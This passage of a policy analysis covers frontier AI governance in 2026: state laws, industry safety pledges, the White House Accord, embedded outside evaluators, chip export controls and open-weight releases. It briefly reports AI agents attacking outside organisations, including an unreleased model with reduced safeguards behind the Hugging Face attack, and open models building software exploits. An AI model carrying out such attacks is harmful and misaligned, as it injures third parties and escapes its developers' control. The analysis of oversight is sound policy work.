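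Defenders can use this information in the six to eight months before followers catch up, and the reports on internal use could add to that time. Leading companies seem to have finished some models about four to seven months before releasing them. If a company started using such a model as soon as training ended, and its next quarterly summary covered the model's risks, the state would learn of those risks at least one to four months before release. Open-weight followers would typically catch up six to eight months after release.

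However, California can't easily pass that warning on, because the law restricts the summaries to staff with a specific need to know and exempts them from public-records requests. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker, but a hospital or software company can't prepare for a danger it hasn't heard about. The developer publishes its risk assessment only when it releases the model, and can leave out whatever would endanger public safety.

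The laws are better suited to dangers from the leading companies. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards inside one of the world's best-equipped companies. A rule that applied to only five such companies would have covered the attack, provided the duty to report was broad enough. Audits and rules on internal use should help with such dangers even if dozens of companies behind the leaders remain unregulated.

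These laws help much less with a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability. A law can make the first company to reach that level add safeguards, but this helps only for the months until someone outside the law releases the weights of a similar model. The thresholds in California, New York and Illinois probably exclude the strongest Chinese open-weight models. Lowering them to include those models would also cover more small American developers, and the states would still struggle to enforce a judgment in China.

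The sponsors of the three state laws didn't expect legislation to keep up with even the leading AI companies. In September 2026, they asked those companies to negotiate limits on the pace of development among themselves, because progress was likely to exceed "the current speed of government action" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

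## Safety agreements among the leading firms

The legislators were asking for a limit on how fast a company could improve its models. The leading AI companies had made several joint safety promises since 2023, but none included such a limit. How useful these promises are depends on whether the companies that matter sign and keep them.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to tell governments and one another about risks, and to protect unreleased weights.

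At first, the signatories included nearly all the leading developers. In September 2024, five developers were within half a year's progress of the capability record, and all but Mistral had signed. By September 2026, six were that close, and three of them (xAI, Alibaba and Moonshot) had never signed.

The July wording also covered only models more powerful than anything yet released, so a company could stay just behind the leaders without the promises ever applying to it. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

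*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company limits which employees can access its model weights. The scores were based on what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

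The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The scores were low partly because companies got no credit for security they hadn't described publicly. But Belfield's 2024 report on the companies' security suggests it was weak in practice too. The White House hadn't set up a way to monitor the promises, and Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies did anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

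OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores. They were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and information about risks. Membership may have raised their scores, but they are also large companies with plenty of staff to write and publish safety documents. All six had signed the White House commitments in July 2023, so any developer missing from the White House list was also missing from the Forum.

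The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed around the Seoul summit in May 2024, had a broader membership that included Mistral, xAI and China's Z.ai, then called Zhipu. The companies promised to define the level at which a risk from their models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. This promise was much stronger than those of 2023, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

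Some of the best cooperation happened outside these agreements. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, having relaxed some of their safeguards for the tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, mainly around misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were less good at resisting attempts to get around their training. In early 2026 several companies went further and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

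### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason was competition. A company that pauses while its rivals continue loses ground, and the rivals build the dangerous model anyway.

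Judging by public benchmarks, Anthropic would rarely have had such a lead. It held the ECI record for only 16% of the time up to September 2026, when it led OpenAI by less than a month's progress. Unreleased models could have given Anthropic a larger lead, but only Anthropic would have known.

The argument against pausing alone is reasonable, and it applies to every other company near the frontier. It also implies that a company can keep a promise to pause much more easily if all its close rivals have made the same one.

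### From Hassabis's proposal to the White House Accord

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models. His model was FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. The blogger freesystems, in *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem*, welcomed the idea and listed four things that make self-regulation credible:

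- independent experts do the assessing;
- staying out is costly;
- enough companies take part to prevent free-riding;
- regulators, insurers or courts give the body's judgments some force.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in the same week. It had none of the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable, and nobody expected Moonshot to join an American standards body.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*) and committed to embedding outside evaluators at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) supported the call to slow down, while Nvidia's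 chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed this one-page document, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

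- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports of the other reviewers.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards, but as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing. It doesn't limit the pace of development either, which may be why Huang could sign it.

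Mark Zuckerberg praised the leaders of "every major American lab" for signing the accord, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). His description is nearly right, since the signatories include five of the six American developers within a year's progress of the record, all except Thinking Machines. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

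The table shows how many of the developers within half a year's progress of the record had signed each agreement.

| Agreement | September 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| White House Accord (2026) | none yet | none yet | 4 of 6 |

The last column counts companies as signatories of the accord a few weeks before they signed it. Alibaba and Moonshot have signed none of the three agreements. The agreements now cover the leading firms less completely, mainly because Chinese companies caught up, not because American ones refused to sign.

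### What evaluators can see inside the companies

The promise to bring in outside evaluators is the easiest to check, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both published terms. Anthropic published first, on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. OpenAI announced its arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

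| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Office space, company hardware and employee-like access for six people | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to |
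| OpenAI: METR | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks examining OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly criticise. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

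OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may still explain publicly how such conditions limited its work.

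OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen access over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thought the arrangements plausibly satisfied the White House Accord, which says little about access, but clearly did not satisfy Altman's pledge. He also noticed that none of the four evaluators would check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

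Anthropic's choices have a different weakness, which is its commercial ties to an evaluator. It pays Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties.

Even an independent evaluator with full access may miss a lot. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one researcher described as often wrong or overconfident.

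### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example of what access can achieve. METR began the project before Amodei's pledge and spent about 11 weeks, until late October, studying internal data and interviewing employees. It found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI that helps with research, and said that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated it.

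Most of this acceleration happened before Amodei's essay, so it doesn't show that he broke a promise. But Anthropic finished training another internal model in September or October, and METR thought the pace could increase further by default. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against that policy.

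Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An agreement to slow down would have the same problem, because the evidence needed to convince rivals that a company has kept its word may also help them move faster. An evaluator trusted by all the signatories could avoid this by publishing only its conclusions.

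METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so an inspector who only counted chips or measured training runs could miss a company breaking the agreement. The signatories would need someone inside each company. Breaking the agreement has also become more tempting, because at 1.9 times the old pace, a company that secretly continued for six months would gain as much as it used to in more than eleven months.

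### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss developers outside the companies' agreements. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

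In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But when the presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

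An alert channel could help contain an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. But it doesn't commit either country to test its models, hold them back or keep their weights private, so as of December 2026 the dialogue hasn't filled the gaps in the companies' agreements.

### How much a short list of companies helped

The companies could agree quickly because there were few of them to persuade. A handful of executives who know one another can meet in one room, and each can see whether the others have signed. The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, METR's team had access to Anthropic after 33 days, and OpenAI announced its evaluators after 65. By comparison, California took a year to go from vetoing SB 1047 to signing SB 53.

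The comparison makes the agreements look a little better than they are, though. The companies had strong reasons to act that autumn, after their own agents had attacked outside organisations and the public had grown alarmed. They also agreed fastest to the least burdensome measures. The accord covers controls and audits that several of them already had in some form. Giving outsiders real access took longer, and OpenAI delivered much less than Altman had promised. Nobody has yet agreed to a specific limit on the pace of development, which would be the most burdensome measure.

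Supporters of such a limit can reply that rivals only need time to build trust, and that evaluators with inside access are a necessary first step. This is a good argument about the companies in the agreement, but it doesn't address those outside it.

### If the leaders paused for six months

If every American company near the frontier stopped improving its models and released nothing new for six months, while Chinese developers kept up their present pace, the Chinese lag would shrink by six months. A general lag of six to eight months would fall to between zero and two months. If the lag were only four months, at the low end of the estimates, the Chinese developers would catch up after four months and be two months ahead by the end of the pause.

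The scores for individual companies support a similar conclusion. In September 2026, Moonshot trailed the ECI record by about four and a half months of progress. Google was about as far behind, so if only Anthropic and OpenAI paused, an American rival would catch up about as soon as a Chinese one.

However, followers might slow down, because some of their progress comes from copying the leaders. Once the leaders stop, followers have no new methods or models to learn from. They could still train on the answers of existing models, but this helps less as their own models approach the same level. To catch up, they would have to rely more on their own computing power.

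According to the lag formula, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute would need about 12.6 months to catch up if copying no longer helped. Followers may also depend on the leaders' ideas for some of their efficiency gains. If those gains fell from threefold to twofold a year while spending continued to triple, effective compute would grow only sixfold a year, so catching up would take 15.4 months.

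| Assumption about the followers | Time to catch up with leaders who have stopped | Position after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Same pace, four-month lag | 4 months | 2 months ahead |
| Same pace, six-month lag | 6 months | Level |
| Same pace, eight-month lag | 8 months | 2 months behind |
| No more benefit from copying | 12.6 months | 6.6 months behind |
| No more copying, and slower efficiency gains | 15.4 months | 9.4 months behind |

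The truth is probably between the third and fourth rows. Thezvi thinks Kimi K3 is closer to the leaders in post-training than in pre-training, which fits the idea that copying helps most with the later stages and that followers would slow down without it. But the benefits of copying wouldn't end immediately. Much of K3's improvement came from its size, and the Chinese developers also learn from one another. A six-month pause would therefore probably eliminate much of the leaders' public lead without putting anyone clearly ahead of them.

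If the leaders finish training models four to seven months before releasing them, they could stop training and still be further ahead than the public scores suggest. A pause of a month or two would set them back only a little on any row of the table, and it would immediately reduce the danger of accidents with new models inside their companies. It would do much less to reduce a danger that begins once models reach a fixed level of ability.

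A longer pause would need the Chinese developers to join. One possible difficulty is that an American pause would use up the lead that Bessent believes brought China into the talks. The number of companies isn't the obstacle, since besides the accord's signatories, only Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Thinking Machines were within a year's progress of the record in September 2026.

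## Chip export controls and limits on open-weight release

Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow Chinese developers by keeping the best AI chips from them, which limits who can train a strong model. American officials have also considered restricting the open-weight models those developers release. These restrictions would affect who can run a strong model that somebody else has trained.

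### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped sales to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on how fast chips exchange data. The H800, which DeepSeek used for V3, had slower connections that kept it under the second limit. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. V3 is weak evidence that the controls failed, because DeepSeek could have bought its chips legally.

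| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the limits to the H800 and to Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-speed memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing of chips and controls on some model weights |
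| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the rental of chips to Chinese companies and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule |

The largest loosening was the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which President Trump announced in December 2025. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse a licence. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which Nvidia still could not sell to China. Nvidia could send China at most half as many H200s as it sold to American customers for use in the United States, and the US government would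 take 25% of the value of each sale.

American officials seem to have concluded that their earlier refusals were speeding up China's own chip industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they hoped allowing China access to a slightly older chip would slow the development of Chinese substitutes without giving up the American lead.

This plan depended on Beijing letting the chips in, and it mostly didn't. In January Chinese authorities limited H200 purchases to special cases such as university research. They reportedly approved imports in March, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips* (2026) reported in May that Nvidia had yet to deliver any. Each of the ten companies could buy up to 75,000. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 75,000 chips could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations in three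 months, nine times the upper estimate for Kimi K3's training.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia's licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason.

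By early December Congress was close to tightening the controls further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package. The bills would restrict chip sales to China, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and help officials trace where exported chips end up. None was law yet, though Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century.

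President Trump's position was less clear. In November he suggested that Chinese companies might be able to buy Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

### Signs that Chinese developers are short of chips

The tenfold gap in total computing power between the United States and China is the most obvious sign that the controls work, and Chinese executives have said the shortage hurts. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and money never had been. Justin Lin, who was leading Alibaba's Qwen team, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could put a huge amount into research.

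Chinese companies' orders are better evidence of a chip shortage than their executives' statements, since a shortage is a convenient excuse for being behind. By January 2026 these companies had ordered about two million H200s for that year, worth more than $54 billion, according to Nvidia sources cited in BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Companies with enough good Chinese chips would hardly have tried to spend that much on an older American one.

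BGR also cites an estimate by Ray Wang, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, that about 60% of China's leading AI models depended on Nvidia hardware.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them. The 2023 rule stopped exports to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't expressly mention renting out a chip's computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then joined the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Much of this trade appeared to be legal, since BIS had advised that its export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

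The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and 758 of them exceed the limit. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take five and a half months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run and between 1.4 and 2.6 years to repeat Kimi K3's. The limit therefore allows experiments and small models, but training a near-frontier model under it would be very slow.

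Splitting the work among several data centres doesn't easily get around this, because the rule treats sites as one if a network joins them into a single pool of computing power. But National Law Review notes that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already covered any data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. But BIS had previously supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed legislation to get that power.

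The rental business seems to have been large. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Some of the affected chips would have served local customers, so the forecast doesn't measure Chinese use. Nvidia expected no loss, because other buyers were waiting for the same chips.

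Smuggling is harder to measure. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one cluster, they could have repeated K3's training in less than a week, even at the upper estimate of the computing power it took. But the chips would have gone to many buyers, and the wide range of the estimate reflects how little outsiders know about the smuggling.

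Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought heavily from Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In July a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for K3, although Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). BIS is investigating. If the accusation is true, the controls failed to keep banned chips from Moonshot, but the developer of China's best open model still needed American chips.

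### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese developers can also train models without Nvidia hardware. The clearest example is Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which Gul says was trained entirely without it. LongCat shows that Chinese chips can train a model many people want to use, but China may not be able to make enough of them for all its developers, and training on them may cost more. BGR cites an August 2025 report that Chinese chipmakers hoped to triple the country's AI chip output in 2026, which would be fast growth from a low base.

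American controls have probably sped up this work by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers who can't buy from Nvidia. But the Chinese government had been spending heavily on domestic chips for years before October 2022, so some of the progress would have happened anyway.

Beijing has turned away H200 chips that Chinese companies want, presumably because it thinks its own chipmakers need protection. This supports the American officials who expected sales to slow the development of Chinese substitutes. Beijing may have had other reasons, including a fear of hidden vulnerabilities, since every H200 had to pass through the United States on its way to China. Whatever the reason, the shortage in China is now partly Beijing's choice, so it is a poor measure of what American controls achieve.

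### How much delay the controls add

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how much computing power Chinese developers would have had without them. American companies would have been ahead even without the controls, because they have richer backers and more paying customers.

The table uses the lag formula to show how much of the lag would be due to the controls, depending on how large the compute gap would have been without them. The calculation assumes that effective compute grows ninefold a year and that American developers have ten times as much of it as Chinese ones.

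| Compute gap without controls | Lag without controls | Delay added by controls |
|---|---|---|
| Eightfold | 11.4 months | 1.2 months |
| Fivefold | 8.8 months | 3.8 months |
| Threefold | 6.0 months | 6.6 months |
| Twofold | 3.8 months | 8.8 months |

Copying shortens the lag, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the delay that controls add. If copying makes up for a factor of three whatever the size of the gap, it shortens the lag by the same number of months with or without controls. The delay from controls then shrinks only if copying would have closed the gap completely had there been no controls.

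A delay of anywhere from a few months to more than half a year is plausible. That is well short of what some supporters hope for, but it isn't small compared with a lag of six to eight months.

The French company Mistral could buy any Nvidia chip it could afford, yet it dropped out of the group of developers within a year's progress of the record, while Moonshot and DeepSeek joined that group. Access to chips therefore isn't enough to keep a developer near the frontier. But Mistral had far less money behind it than Alibaba, so its decline doesn't show how Chinese companies would have fared with the same access.

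It is also hard to judge the controls by what happened after each new rule, because companies stockpile chips when they expect controls and a cluster lasts for several years. The 2023 rule could hardly have affected a model that DeepSeek trained in 2024 on chips it already owned. The lag got shorter in some periods when the controls were tightening, but it might have shortened more without them.

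### Decisions about weights from GPT-2 to 2024

Chip controls do nothing about a model whose weights are already public. OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to limit such a release in February 2019, when it published only the smallest version of GPT-2 because it worried about uses such as fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already trained and published their own version of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so even in 2019 holding back the weights gained only about six months.

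In 2023, Meta tried to restrict LLaMA to approved researchers, but the attempt failed within a week. That July, the company itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify limits on open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. It focused on marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond the danger already posed by closed models and other tools.

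That advice was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it assumed that the government could still act later. In July 2024, the best open-weight model came from Meta, which American law could have restricted. Two years later, the best ones came from China. Restricting Meta wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, since DeepSeek and Alibaba were already publishing their weights and would have had one fewer competitor.

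The Diffusion Rule's control on weights wouldn't have helped either. It applied only to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS removed it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, leaving the American government eleven days to decide whether to act.

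By 20 July, Axios had reported that parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and that K3 was reviving those efforts. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, relays the report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions that week. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

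Small American companies quickly objected to a ban on Chinese AI. On 22 July the Little Tech Association sent the administration a letter from 179 start-ups. The letter called a ban "a tax on intelligence", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). One of the association's members, Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would close at once, according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, told people to stop panicking about Kimi.

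More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, then signed an open letter supporting open models. The government took no action afterwards, and K3 stayed available. This account comes from FuneralAI, a satirical Chinese blog, which adds that so many companies would never have defended a closed model.

It isn't clear that the letters changed the outcome. Herald Business cites a Politico report that senior officials discussed the issue on the evening of 20 July but never seriously considered an outright ban. The signatories also had commercial motives, as Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and many start-ups depend on cheap models. Anthropic, which had pressed lawmakers to act against distillation, had a commercial motive too, as it competes with Moonshot for customers.

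The strongest argument against a ban was that criminals abroad and Americans willing to break the rule could still have downloaded K3, even if law-abiding American companies stopped using it. The Little Tech Association similarly wrote that banning downloads wouldn't stop the models from spreading. A ban on commercial use might have cost Moonshot some income, since FuneralAI says that American companies pay Moonshot when they deploy K3. Reducing Moonshot's income is a reason to use such a ban against a business rival, but it has little to do with the danger from the model.

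### What open weights give people and what they take away

UK AISI points out that once weights are public, the developer can no longer watch for misuse or improve its safeguards, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private computers. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards, even when left in place, did not prevent it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was turning Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

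Open weights also have benefits, some of them for safety. Researchers can study a model's internals, which they can't do through a company's paid service, and AISI uses open models for some of its work. A business that builds on downloaded weights doesn't have to worry that the provider will change or withdraw the model. A hospital or law firm can use a model while keeping confidential records on its own computers.

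Countries without a leading developer have a great deal to gain from open weights. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages that a Singaporean programme built on Alibaba's weights. The newspaper belongs to China's Communist Party, which wants to advertise Chinese models, but the example is good. Without open weights, Singapore would have had to rent a foreign model or pay for its own pre-training.

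Open models also limit the power of the few frontier companies. If only three companies could offer strong AI, they could charge what they liked and decide who got to use it. A customer who can switch to an open model six months older has some protection against that.

Almost every open model brings these benefits, but the serious dangers come from a few abilities, which is a good reason to judge each release by what it adds to the open models already available. K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so its release added some danger, but far less than publishing the weights of the best closed models would have.

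### Using the lag to prepare

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that if governments can't stop a capability from spreading, they can still prepare for it. As a capability gets cheaper, she wrote, keeping it from people takes increasingly intrusive controls. But the first models to have it are expensive, so for a time only a few companies have them. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer and wants society to use it to strengthen its defences.

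Her proposal doesn't require anyone to control Chinese developers, which is a great advantage over the other policies, but the buffer may be too short. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards.

Six or seven months may be enough for a software company to fix many of the flaws in its products, but a hospital may need years to replace machines whose manufacturer no longer updates them. Before any model has the dangerous ability, governments would need to start on a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Toner's approach therefore works best when people can see which ability is coming next.

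Using the lag to prepare also requires that defenders have access to the leading models from the start. If only large technology companies can use them, a small water utility gets no preparation time from the lag. Defenders who could use a model as soon as its training ended would have roughly 10 to 15 months before an open model caught up, including the four to seven months between training and release.

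Defenders have already run out of time to prepare for attacks like GLM-5.3's on Firefox. The remedy is to get updates to users as soon as the fix becomes public. Defenders can at least use the same model, at no greater cost than the attacker.

Most people can't run a strong open model at home when it first comes out. K3 needs a rack of expensive chips, so most users rent it from a hosting company, which can refuse to serve obvious criminals. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less. If that still holds, hosting companies can screen users for up to four to six months after a typical open model catches up with the frontier, before people can run something similar on a home computer. Well-funded attackers don't have to wait, because they can buy or rent their own servers.

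Chip controls can lengthen the buffer. In the lag formula, each doubling of the gap in computing power adds just under four months, provided that copying doesn't make up the difference. Delaying a capability's arrival in China is a more realistic aim than keeping it out for good, and the controls are more useful if somebody uses the extra months.

A delay in publishing weights would help in the same way. Moonshot planned to wait eleven days between announcing K3 and publishing its weights, and it waited twelve days with K3.1 Pro. During that time it could still have withdrawn the model or added safeguards. A three-month delay with outside testing would have given defenders much of the benefit of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, and the model would still have become open to everyone. The United States can't impose a delay on Moonshot, but it could propose one in its AI talks with China, since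 a delay would restrict Chinese companies much less than a ban on open weights.
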